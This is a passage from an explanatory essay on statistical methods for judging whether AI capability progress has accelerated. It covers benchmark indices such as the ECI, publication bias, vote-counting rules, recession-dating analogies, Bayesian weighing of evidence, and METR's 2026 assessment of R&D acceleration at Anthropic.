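AI indicators form very few clusters. Benchmarks that score the same models belong in one cluster, and revenue, chip prices and staff surveys might make three more. In the four-indicator example, pairing 1.9 with 1.4 and 2.0 with 1.0 gives a standard error of 0.05, less than half the figure for independent errors. Pairing 1.9 with 2.0 and 1.4 with 1.0 gives 0.18. If all four are in one cluster, the estimated variance is zero, because deviations from an average always add up to zero. It is more honest to try several plausible correlations and report how the interval changes.

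### Indicators that nobody publishes

An average can include only published indicators. Suppose people publish an indicator only when its acceleration is significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. With a log standard error of 0.25, only ratios above 1.51 would be published.

| True ratio of every indicator | Average ratio among those published |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.67 |
| 1.2 | 1.73 |
| 1.5 | 1.84 |

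The published average is nearly the same whether the true ratio is 1 or 1.5. Adding more indicators filtered this way would narrow the interval around the wrong number.

Milder selection also distorts the result. If nobody had published the flat indicator in the example, the pooled ratio would be 1.75 instead of 1.52. Most of the evidence that indicators differ would also disappear, because the other three agree fairly well with each other.

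Unpublished flat indicators could change the conclusion. Four of them would lower the pooled ratio from 1.52 to 1.23, and 14 would lower it to 1.10. Dozens of AI benchmarks exist, so 14 is not implausible.

Medical researchers look for selective publication with a funnel plot, a graph of each estimate against its standard error. Imprecise studies need large effects to reach significance, so selection leaves a gap where small, imprecise studies with weak results should be. The usual advice is not to test for such a gap with fewer than ten estimates. With AI indicators, the plot could also look lopsided even if people had published everything, because the least precise indicators are often new benchmarks with short records, and these tend to test the skills that have improved most.

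Selection can also happen if companies report only their models' best benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks that at least one leading developer had publicized with benchmarks that none had. Models looked more capable on the publicized ones, by about two months of progress at the recent pace. But random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large, with an average p-value of 0.22. This result is reassuring but limited, because it concerns the level of the scores and not their slope. A boost from selective reporting would look like an acceleration only if it grew over time.

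### How the ECI merges benchmarks

Building an index first avoids averaging ratios. The original version of the ECI, by Ho and colleagues, uses the formula given earlier, in which a model's score on a benchmark follows the S-curve 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). Here *x* is *a* × (capability − difficulty), and *a* is the benchmark's discrimination, or steepness. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty therefore scores 50%.

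The formula can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose two benchmarks both have *a* = 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0. A model that scores 73% on the easy benchmark has a capability of 1. If the same model scores 27% on the hard benchmark, that benchmark must have a difficulty of 2. A newer model that scores 50% on the hard benchmark then has a capability of 2, even though it was never tested on the easy one.

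With real data, all the values have to be estimated together. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Adding a constant to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would stretching the scale, so they fixed one benchmark's difficulty at 0 and its steepness at 1. They chose the other 253 values to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values. Epoch AI's published scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The size of a point is arbitrary and doesn't affect the slope ratio.

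The fit uses no release dates, so a steady trend in the index is a finding, not an assumption. But whether the trend is straight depends on the S-curve, because the choice of curve affects how far apart the models are on the scale. Ho and colleagues also tried straight lines cut off at 0% and 100%, which predicted held-out scores about equally well, so we can't tell from the data which curve is right.

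Epoch AI has since changed how it fits the index. Its *Methodology* describes combining Bayesian modelling with item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Barry (2026) writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the Bayesian version's uncertainty estimates are better justified.

### What the ECI has shown

Epoch AI's first dedicated test for an acceleration covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which had set a record. The test fitted two lines that met at a break, trying 5,000 possible dates for the break and keeping the one that fit best. That date was 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

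Epoch AI also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon, which it dated to October 2024. When the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the two ECI slopes correspond to doubling times of about seven and four months, a bigger change than 40%. The ECI's slope ratio is uncertain enough to account for the difference.

Epoch AI compared the bent line with a straight one using two standard scores, AIC and BIC, which penalise a model for each extra parameter. Both favoured the bend, by factors of 13.5 and 5.7. But they penalise the break date like any other parameter, which is too small a penalty for a date found by searching the data. If the date had been fixed in advance, the published AIC values would imply a one-sided p-value of about 0.003. Adapting the earlier formula for idealised indicators to this search, which covered the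 middle 80% of the record, raises the p-value to about 0.02. That is still fairly good evidence, although the formula assumes independent errors and record-setting scores violate that assumption.

In a short notice about the result, Epoch AI advised caution with ECI estimates from before 2023 because they are based on few benchmarks. It says that leaving them out does not substantially change its conclusions. The first analysis did not consider smooth exponential growth as an alternative to a sudden break. Epoch AI's later comparison of eight curve shapes partly addressed this omission.

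In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, which gave the 14 and 6 points a year quoted earlier. Progress in non-reasoning models was uneven, however. Their record score rose by only 0.3 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 over the next year. So non-reasoning models seem to have sped up too, starting before the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024, which fits a break in April. But much of this depends on GPT-4's score, which has a 90% interval of 121 to 130, so the record may not have been flat in the first year.

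The same analysis projected the reasoning trend forward, so scores published later can test it. In early September the record was almost 3 points below the trend. Then the scores rose quickly. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported a record of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. The projection for that week was 168, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174, so Fable 5.2 was at the upper limit.

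This is suggestive, but there are two reasons to discount it. First, the interval is for a single new record-setter, and the highest of several autumn releases had more chances to land near the top. Second, GPT-6 Astra's score had risen from 166 to 169 by November. If all the top scores had risen by 3 points, Fable 5.2 would be only about 3 points above the September trend instead of 6. And as with Mythos Preview in April, one high score can't show whether progress jumped or the trend became steeper.

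### Where the choices go

An index replaces many tests with one, so the analyst doesn't need to correct for the number of indicators or estimate the correlation between their slope changes. But the analyst still has to choose which benchmarks to include and how to weight them.

If every benchmark scores the same models and the break date is fixed, the slope change of a weighted average of scores is exactly the weighted average of the benchmarks' slope changes. The speed-up ratios can still differ. Suppose one benchmark goes from 2 points a year to 4, while another stays at 10. Averaging the logs of the two ratios and converting back gives a speed-up of 1.41. An index that adds the two scores goes from 12 points a year to 14, a ratio of only 1.17, because most of its growth comes from the faster benchmark, which did not speed up.

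The ECI's formula determines how much weight each benchmark gets. In a least-squares fit, a benchmark's influence on a model's estimated capability is proportional to the square of *a* × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *a* is the benchmark's steepness and *p* is the model's predicted score. A benchmark on which the model scores 50% therefore counts about 28 times as much as an equally steep one on which it scores 95%. This is sensible, because it's hard to tell how capable a model is from a nearly perfect score, but it means that the ECI measures each generation of models with a different set of benchmarks. If newer benchmarks are 1.5 times as steep, as Lewis calculated, each also has 2.25 times the influence of an older one at the same score.

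The weights also depend on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves essentially doubles its weight, even though the questions and answers are the same. Suppose three equally weighted benchmarks imply that a new model has gained 10, 4 and 4 points, for an average of 6. Splitting the first one this way raises the average to 7. Ho and colleagues suggest fitting the index to individual questions instead, but many benchmarks don't publish results in that form. Fitting to questions would also give a benchmark with thousands of questions far more weight than one with fifty, unless the analyst adjusted for it.

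To test how much the choice of benchmarks matters, Ho and colleagues refitted the index to 100 random subsets of them. The median slope over the whole period was 0.54 units a year, close to the 0.55 in the main analysis, and 95% of the slopes were between 0.43 and 0.64. This supports the long-run trend more than the acceleration, because subsets with similar overall slopes can still differ in when and how much progress sped up. Random subsets also can't correct for a list that leans toward mathematics and reasoning, as Ho and colleagues think theirs probably does.

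A single score can hide differences between fields. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, with a record 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall but reached 167 on software engineering. The index may also miss some abilities. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

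The ECI also accepts only scores between 0 and 1, which excludes revenue, chip prices and surveys. An analyst who wants to include them has to average ratios or combine p-values instead.

### Testing for a shared break date

Bai, Lumsdaine and Stock (1998), in *Testing For and Dating Common Breaks in Multivariate Time Series*, developed a test for a break at one common date in several series. The analyst searches the candidate dates once for the whole group rather than separately for each series. At each date, every series can change by its own amount, and the analyst measures how much better the whole system fits, accounting for the correlation between errors. The test statistic is the largest improvement across all the dates.

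For the four slope ratios in the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.6 and a date fixed in advance, the joint test statistic is 16.3. The average contributes 4.0 of this, and the differences between indicators contribute 12.3. The p-value is about 0.003, compared with 0.046 for a two-sided test of the average alone. This is strong evidence that at least one slope changed, because shared luck could not have raised some estimates while leaving one flat. The evidence for a *general* acceleration is no stronger than before. The joint test also counts slowdowns as changes. Searching over dates would raise both p-values.

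A break date shared by several series is easier to estimate than separate dates for each. Bai and colleagues showed that the confidence interval for the date narrows as more series share the break, but not as the record gets longer. They applied the method to output growth in three European countries, and to consumption, investment and output in the United States. The gain would be modest for AI benchmarks, because four series with errors correlated at 0.6 provide only about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

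The method also assumes that the break occurs in all the indicators at the same time. That is plausible for benchmarks, because a new model affects all of them on the day it comes out, but less plausible for revenue, because customers take time to adopt a better model. An analyst could allow for a delay, but would have to fix its length in advance to avoid searching over possible delays as well.

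### Aggregating first or dating each series first

*Estimating turning points using large data sets* (Stock and Watson, 2014) compares two ways of dating recessions. One is to combine the data into an aggregate, such as total output, and find its turning point. The other, which goes back to Burns and Mitchell in 1946, is to find the turning point of each series and then the date around which they cluster. Stock and Watson treated the series as a sample from a larger population, which let them calculate a standard error for the date. They used 270 monthly series on the US economy from 1959 to 2010.

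The two approaches can disagree when benchmarks speed up at different times. Suppose half the benchmarks speed up from 6 to 12 points a year in January 2024, and the other half do the same in January 2025. Their average gains 6 points a year before 2024, 9 during 2024, and 12 afterwards. A search for one break in the average would probably pick a date in the middle of 2024, when no benchmark sped up. Dating each benchmark's break separately would show two clusters, one in each January.

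Stock and Watson's method assumes that a turning point occurred and estimates when. Recessions are usually obvious enough to justify that assumption, but whether AI progress has accelerated at all is still in dispute. If we estimate the date when each benchmark's slope changed, the dates could cluster even if no slope ever changed, because a model release that happens to be unusually good can raise scores on many benchmarks at once.

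The individual dates would also be very imprecise. Even for the ECI, which pools dozens of benchmarks, the interval for the break date is 17 months wide. In a single benchmark with only a year of data before the suspected break, the break can hardly be dated. For benchmarks, it therefore makes more sense to aggregate first and then check whether subsets such as mathematics and coding break at about the same time. Dating each series first is more useful for comparing a benchmark index with revenue or chip prices, which have no common scale and may well respond at different times. Stock and Watson also considered samples divided into groups, so that a sector with many series would not dominate the result. AI indicators need the same precaution because thirty coding benchmarks would otherwise outweigh a single revenue series.

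## Voting rules that count accelerating indicators

An analyst can test each indicator for acceleration and count how many pass, rather than pooling the indicators or estimating when each one sped up. A result such as "three of four measures sped up" is easy to understand. The method also needs no common scale, so revenue and benchmark scores can go into the same count. But the count doesn't show how strong each result was, and a few lucky model releases can make several indicators pass at once.

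### How often *k* of *n* happens by chance

A *k*-of-*n* rule declares an acceleration when at least *k* of *n* indicators pass their own tests. If none has accelerated and their errors are independent, the chance of exactly *j* false alarms is

C(*n*, *j*) × *a*^*j* × (1 − *a*)^(*n* − *j*)

where *a* is the significance level of each test and C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* indicators from *n*. Adding this up from *j* = *k* to *n* gives the rule's false-alarm rate. For ten indicators tested at 5%, the rate is 40% if one vote is enough, 8.6% for two votes, 1.2% for three and 0.1% for four.

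This calculation fails when the indicators' errors are correlated, because false alarms then come in clusters. In the one-factor model used earlier, three or more of ten unchanged indicators pass 4.6% of the time when the correlation is 0.3, and 6.7% of the time when it is 0.6. The 6.7% rate is nearly six times the rate for independent errors. At a correlation of 0.6, the analyst would need to require four votes to bring the false alarm rate below 5%.

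The analyst also has to fix *k* and the significance level in advance. Five of the ten p-values in the example set are below 0.05, which satisfies a three-of-ten rule but not a majority rule. Only one is below 0.01, so even a two-of-ten rule fails at that level.

The three-of-ten rule's 1.2% false-alarm rate applies only when no indicator has accelerated, so passing the rule is not strong evidence that three have. Suppose two indicators have accelerated so sharply that they always pass, and the other eight have not changed pace. The rule is then passed whenever any of the eight gives a false alarm, which happens 34% of the time if their errors are independent.

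### Epoch AI's three of four

Epoch AI reached a verdict of this kind in April 2026, when *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found acceleration in three of four measures. The four measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML V2. Epoch AI built the two indices itself by fitting an S-curve like the ECI's to results on individual questions.

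It prepared each data set in four ways. One kept only the models that set a record on release, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the records to daily values, one by carrying the best score forward and the other by drawing a line between successive records. Drawing a line keeps more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

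Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each version of the data:

- a single straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
- a line with one break, if the data justified it
- a line with a slowly growing logarithmic term
- a quadratic
- a power law
- an exponential
- a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date

To compare the curves, it fitted each one to the early part of the record and measured how far the curve's predictions missed the later scores, then added one observation to the early part and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly on their errors over the following six months, a criterion set in advance. It also checked whether leaving out one observation, or a tenth of the daily data, changed which curve ranked first.

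For the three measures that accelerated, the pair of separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models jumped to a higher level and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. For WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. The broad conclusions were the same for all four versions of the data.

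Predicting unseen scores is a sensible safeguard against curves that merely fit old noise. But only one of the eight curves rules out acceleration, so if the true trend were straight, one of the other seven would sometimes win by chance. Epoch AI doesn't estimate how often. The early windows also pose a problem for the winning curve. For the ECI, the first window ends in June 2024, before any reasoning model existed, and Epoch AI doesn't explain how it predicted reasoning models from windows that contained none.

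The false-alarm rate of each vote matters a great deal. As an illustration only, suppose that four independent detectors each had the 38% false-alarm rate of the break detector described earlier. With no acceleration, three or more of them would agree on one 16% of the time:

4 × 0.38³ × 0.62 + 0.38⁴ ≈ 0.157

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance would be about 1 in 2,000. Neither figure applies to Epoch AI's result, because Epoch AI compared curves instead of using that detector, and nobody has measured the false-alarm rate of its method. The same kind of simulation could produce the right figure.

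The votes are also not independent. Lewis describes the mathematics index as a subset of the ECI's benchmarks, and the ECI and the time horizon already count as little more than one indicator. The three positive results are therefore weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

WeirdML's negative vote is also weak evidence, because its short record gave the test little power. Suppose the test had a 33% chance of detecting a real acceleration and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Finding no acceleration would then multiply the odds of acceleration by 0.67/0.95, or about 0.7. With a 90% chance of detection, it would multiply them by about 0.1. A simple count would record either result as one negative vote.

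Epoch AI's other explanation for the flat result is that companies have not focused their recent training on conditions as restrictive as WeirdML's. If so, WeirdML detected a real difference, and the other three measures sped up partly because they lean toward programming and mathematics. Adding more indicators from those two fields to the vote could not settle which explanation is right, so Epoch AI would like to add benchmarks from other fields.

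### How counting loses power

A rule that counts accelerating indicators can get worse at detecting a real acceleration as the number of indicators grows. Hedges and Olkin (1980) showed this problem in *Vote counting methods in research synthesis*, where the votes were studies of a treatment and reviewers counted how many had found a significant effect.

The loss is easy to reproduce. In the earlier example, a single test at 5% detects a true rise of 3 points a year, measured with a standard error of 2.5, about 33% of the time. Suppose every indicator has accelerated by this amount, their errors are independent, and the rule requires at least half of the indicators to be significant.

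| Indicators | Chance that at least half are significant | Chance that the average is significant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 98% |
| 20 | 9% | over 99% |
| 40 | 2% | over 99% |

As the list grows, the share of significant results settles near 33%, and a share of one half becomes less likely. With forty indicators, the rule therefore almost never detects the acceleration, even though all of them have sped up. Averaging the estimates from the same data almost always detects it. An analyst who knows only whether each result is significant could require a smaller share. With enough independent indicators, any required share between 5% and 33% would distinguish this acceleration from no change.

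Counting can also suggest an effect where there is little or none. *Why vote-counting is bad* gives a hypothetical example of two small studies, with 50 people in total, that each find a large effect, and a third with 550 people that finds almost none. Two of the three results are significant, but most of the evidence points to an effect near zero. An analyst could similarly conclude that AI progress is accelerating because two new benchmarks show acceleration, even though they cover only a handful of models each and an index covering hundreds shows none.

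A count of significant results also leaves out the size and timing of each change. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the ECI accelerated by 90% and the time horizon by 40%, at estimated dates six months apart, but each would count as one vote.

### Condorcet's theorem and correlated votes

The case for trusting a majority goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who proved the first jury theorem in 1785. If voters are independent and each is right with the same probability, above one half, then the majority's chance of being right rises with the number of voters and approaches 100%. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time with 11 voters and about 98% of the time with 101.

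A vote can be less accurate than a single indicator even when the indicators satisfy the condition on accuracy. The test in the last example is right 95% of the time when nothing has changed and 33% of the time when progress has accelerated. If the two cases are equally likely, it is right 64% of the time overall, which meets the condition. A vote of forty such tests under the half-or-more rule is almost always right in the first case but right only 2% of the time in the second, or about 51% overall, compared with 64% for a single test. Condorcet's assumption of independence fails here even if the measurement errors are independent, because whether progress has really accelerated affects every test's chance of being right.

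A stronger version of the theorem requires each voter to be right more than half the time whichever answer is true. Few single indicators of AI progress would meet that standard, because each would need a better than even chance of detecting a real acceleration.

Correlated errors are another problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that voters who never influence each other can still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same way of thinking. Benchmarks don't influence each other, but their errors can still be correlated because they score the same models.

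The theorem may still fail if we consider the votes only after fixing everything they share. Given a particular batch of models, the remaining errors might well be independent, but if that batch was unusually lucky, most benchmarks would wrongly show an acceleration, so the voters would no longer be right more often than not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence. It concludes that larger groups can plausibly be more reliable, but that even a huge group can be wrong.

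In Dietrich and List's *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, jurors respond to a shared body of evidence and not directly to the truth, so adding jurors cannot correct misleading evidence. If each AI benchmark is treated as a juror, the shared evidence is the set of models released since the suspected break.

In the one-factor model, if errors are correlated at 0.6 and every indicator has the same true rise, the half-or-more rule's detection rate would level off at 28% as indicators are added, and its false-alarm rate at 1.7%. Testing the average at the 5% level would detect the acceleration 46% of the time. Correlation therefore keeps the power of the count from falling to zero, but it also means that adding indicators can never make the answer clear.

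### Testing whether at least *k* have accelerated

Benjamini and Heller (2008), in *Screening for Partial Conjunction Hypotheses*, developed a test for the claim that people often want a count to support. Its null hypothesis is that *fewer than k* of the *n* indicators have accelerated. The partial conjunction test works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values and set aside the *k* − 1 smallest.
2. Combine the remaining *n* − *k* + 1 with a method such as Bonferroni or Fisher's.
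3. Treat the result as the p-value for "at least *k* have accelerated".

If fewer than *k* indicators have accelerated, at least *n* − *k* + 1 have not. In the worst case, the accelerated indicators have p-values close to zero and are exactly the ones the analyst sets aside. The remaining p-values then all come from unchanged indicators, so the combined p-value is valid. In any other case, the remaining p-values are at least as large as those of some equally large group of unchanged indicators, which makes the test more conservative.

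To test whether at least three indicators in the example set have accelerated, we set aside the two smallest p-values, 0.003 and 0.012. Bonferroni then multiplies the smallest of the remaining eight, 0.021, by 8 to give 0.17. The table repeats this for other values of *k* and adds two other ways of combining the p-values.

| At least | Bonferroni, any dependence | Fisher, independent errors | Stouffer, correlation of 0.6 |
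|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.00015 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.002 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.014 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.059 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

Five indicators have individual p-values below 0.05, but no column supports the claim that five have accelerated. Fisher's method supports the claim that at least three have, if the errors are independent. Bonferroni, which makes no assumption about correlation, supports only the claim that at least one has, and the adjusted version of Stouffer's method falls just short of supporting even that.

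An analyst who chooses one column beforehand can work down it and stop at the first p-value above 0.05 without further correction. If exactly two indicators have really accelerated, the analyst can overstate the number only when the test for "at least three" passes, and that single test has at most a 5% chance of passing wrongly.

### Diffusion indexes and the recession committee

Economists have long used counts of indicators to judge whether an economy is in recession, and judging whether AI progress in general has sped up is a similar problem. A diffusion index, for example, is the share of series that are moving in a given direction. An AI version could be the share of indicators whose measured slope has risen, whether or not the rise is statistically significant.

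In the example set, the slope rose for eight of the ten indicators (those with p-values below 0.5), so the diffusion index is 80%. If nothing had changed, the index would average 50%. It would still reach 80% or more about 5% of the time if the indicators' errors were independent, and 31% of the time if the errors had a correlation of 0.6. A high diffusion index therefore describes how broad a change looks but is weak evidence that the change is real.

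A committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, dates US recessions. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating*, the committee judges a decline by its depth, its diffusion across the economy and its duration. A recession has to meet each criterion to some degree, but an extreme result on one can make up for a weaker result on another. The committee called the downturn of early 2020 a recession, even though it lasted only two months, because it was so deep and widespread.

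The committee looks mainly at six monthly series, including income, employment and industrial production, but it has no fixed rule for weighting them. Hall's *The business cycle dating process* shows why a mechanical rule is difficult. The series behind the 1990 recession decision peaked at different times, so a count could have changed from one month to the next.

The committee has also waited between 4 and 12 months to announce the start of a recession, and up to 21 months to announce the end of one, according to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*. In return, it has not changed any announced date since it was created in 1978. A similar committee for AI could weigh the size of a speed-up, its breadth and how long it had lasted, and would avoid mistaking one strong release for a trend. But the NBER committee takes about seven months on average to announce the start of a recession, and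 in that time the ECI would gain about 8 points at the recent rate of 14 a year. A committee that slow could produce a reliable history of AI progress but would be little use for early warning.

### What the Sahm rule got wrong in 2024

The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a faster rule in 2019. It signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its low of the past year. In *Has the Recession Started?*, Michaillat and Saez (2024) found that the rule would have detected all nine US recessions between 1960 and 2022 with no false alarms.

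The rule signalled a recession on 2 August 2024, when the July unemployment figures came out. Sahm doubted the signal the same day (Daniel, 2024). In an article cited by Fortune (2024), she explained that the rule doesn't distinguish between unemployment rising because employers want fewer workers and unemployment rising because more people are looking for work. Immigration had been adding to the number of people looking. The NBER committee has not declared a recession, and its chronology still lists February 2020 as the latest peak.

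The rule's perfect record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because economists had chosen the lowest threshold that gave no false alarms in the same historical data. Since its publication, the rule has signalled a recession correctly in 2020 and apparently wrongly in 2024. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) found that it also does poorly elsewhere. If an analyst tuned a voting rule until it detected only the AI acceleration of 2024, it would have the same weakness and would be fitted to one event instead of nine.

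Michaillat and Saez tried to improve on the rule by requiring both a rise in unemployment and a fall in job vacancies. Their indicator is the smaller of the two changes. In June 2003 unemployment gave a misleading signal and vacancies gave a much weaker one, while in July 1967 the misleading signal came from vacancies. Because such errors rarely coincided, Michaillat and Saez could lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 points, which cut the delay in detecting recessions from 2.1 months to 0.8.

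But their rule also signalled a possible recession in 2024, even earlier than Sahm's. Vacancies had been falling from abnormally high levels since 2022, an after-effect of the pandemic that Michaillat and Saez describe as misleading. By August 2024 their combined indicator stood at 0.54, the same as the reading for unemployment alone, so the rule in effect required only one signal, with a lower threshold than Sahm's.

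Employ America's *Even if Sahm rules might not be right this time the Fed* noted that three versions of the Sahm rule gave the same signal, and concluded that the central bank should take the risk of recession seriously. That may have been sound advice, but all three versions relied on unemployment, so their agreement added little evidence that a recession had begun.

### Whether agreement across domains counts for more

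The 2024 signals are a reason to give more weight to agreement between indicators from different domains. The partial conjunction test can show how much this weighting might matter. Suppose the ten indicators in the example set belong to five domains, with two in each. The analyst gets one p-value per domain by doubling the smaller of the domain's two p-values, which is valid however closely the two indicators are correlated, and then combines the domain p-values using Fisher's method.

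If each domain contains one of the five smallest p-values, the domain p-values are 0.006, 0.024, 0.042, 0.068 and 0.096, and the claim that at least four of the five domains contain an acceleration has a p-value of 0.039. If the p-values are instead paired in order of size, with 0.003 and 0.012 in one domain, the next two in another, and so on, even the claim that at least two domains contain an acceleration has a p-value of 0.13. Whether the same ten p-values support a broad acceleration or only a narrow one therefore depends on how they are grouped into domains.

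This advantage depends on the domains having independent errors. If the analyst combines the domains with the Bonferroni method, which allows for any dependence, both arrangements support an acceleration in only one domain.

Benchmarks from different categories are not very independent of each other. Taken at face value, the median correlations Epoch AI found imply that two benchmarks from the same category count as 1.12 independent benchmarks, and two from different categories count as only 1.19.

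A cross-check can also share a measurement error with the indicator it is meant to check. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the concern that METR's tasks cover only coding and uses the broader ECI as a sanity check. This is reasonable protection against an oddity in coding, but not against the artefact that Lewis suspects the two measures share.

Still, agreement across domains also helps show that acceleration is broad, and this doesn't require independent errors. Ten coding benchmarks could prove that progress in coding had accelerated without providing evidence about law, biology or office work. Modest acceleration in each of several fields is more relevant to a claim about AI progress in general than an overwhelming result in one. The most useful additional votes would come from work that is hard to check automatically, and from measures such as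 revenue.

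## Weighing unlike evidence in one judgment

A vote gives a staff poll the same weight as an index fitted to hundreds of models, and it has no place for an interview with a researcher. Bayesian reasoning can put all of these on one scale, the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of seeing the evidence if progress has accelerated, divided by the probability of seeing it if progress has not. The analyst multiplies the ratios by the prior odds, which express how plausible an acceleration was beforehand:

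posterior odds = prior odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × …

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 10% probability means odds of 1 to 9.

### Turning evidence into a ratio

For a benchmark index, the analyst can calculate the ratio from the estimate and its standard error. In the earlier example, the slope rose by 3 points a year with a standard error of 1.5. If the errors follow a bell curve, this estimate is 7.4 times as likely under a true rise of 3 as under no change. The ratio falls to 4.5 for a true rise of 1.5 and to 1 for a true rise of 6. So the analyst has to specify the size of the acceleration before calculating how strongly the evidence supports it.

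There is no such formula for a survey, so the analyst has to judge how often staff would report a large gain if research had sped up, and how often they would if it hadn't. Kwa cites a METR trial from early 2025 in which software developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20%, when it had slowed them down by about 20%. If staff would report a large gain 90% of the time when research had sped up and 60% of the time when it hadn't, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. The wording of the question matters too. In METR's May 2026 survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported gain in the value of the work was only 1.4x to 2x.

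Compute and headcount need different treatment because they are possible causes of an acceleration. Suppose an analyst is already sure that a company's progress has sped up, and thinks there is a 40% chance that the main cause is AI assistance, a 30% chance that it is faster growth in compute, and a 30% chance that it is hiring or something else. If the company's records rule out compute, the chance that AI assistance is the main cause rises to 40/70, or about 57%. The records change the analyst's view of the cause, but they are not further evidence that progress sped up.

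### How five signals can count as one

Suppose the prior probability of an acceleration is 10%, and five signals each have a likelihood ratio of 3, meaning each is three times as likely to appear if progress is accelerating as if it is not. If the signals are independent, the ratios multiply to 243, which raises the odds to 27 to 1 and the probability to 96%. If all five repeat the same measurement, the combined ratio is only 3 and the probability is 25%.

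To be exact, the second ratio has to take the first signal as given. Once an analyst knows that one coding benchmark has jumped, a jump in a similar benchmark is likely whether or not progress has accelerated, so the second jump's ratio is close to 1. If the errors follow a bell curve, every pair has the same correlation *r*, and an acceleration would raise every signal by the same number of standard errors, the combined ratio is 3 to the power of *n*, where *n* is the effective number of indicators defined earlier.

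| Correlation between errors | Combined ratio | Probability, from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 243 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 51 | 85% |
| 0.3 | 12 | 57% |
| 0.6 | 5 | 36% |
| 1 | 3 | 25% |

The probability of an acceleration falls as the correlation between signals rises, and most of the fall happens at modest correlations. An analyst who doesn't know whether the correlation is 0.1 or 0.6 can't tell whether an acceleration is very likely or probably absent, even if everyone agrees about each signal on its own. It is therefore safer to group the signals that share data, give each group one likelihood ratio, and multiply only across groups.

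### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had to weigh nearly all these kinds of evidence together in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the work between 12 August and 29 October, and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. METR's list of the data, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), includes training compute, benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR worked from these records and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

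Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR shared its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. According to METR, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

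Other facts about the process also call for caution. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though it accepts access and free use of models from the companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

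The main public evidence is the AECI. Bot Mutiny reports METR's estimate that the slope since October 2025 is 1.9 times the earlier slope, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

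We can turn these figures into a rough likelihood ratio for a doubling of the pace against no change. On a logarithmic scale, the published interval implies a standard error of about 0.16, which makes an estimate of 1.9 about 3,000 times as likely if the pace doubled than if it stayed the same. But this ignores the uncertainty from the analysis choices. If we treat the range from 1.1 to 2.9 as four standard deviations wide, the total standard error rises to 0.29 and the ratio falls to about 11. That is still good evidence, enough to raise a 10% prior probability of a doubling to 55%.

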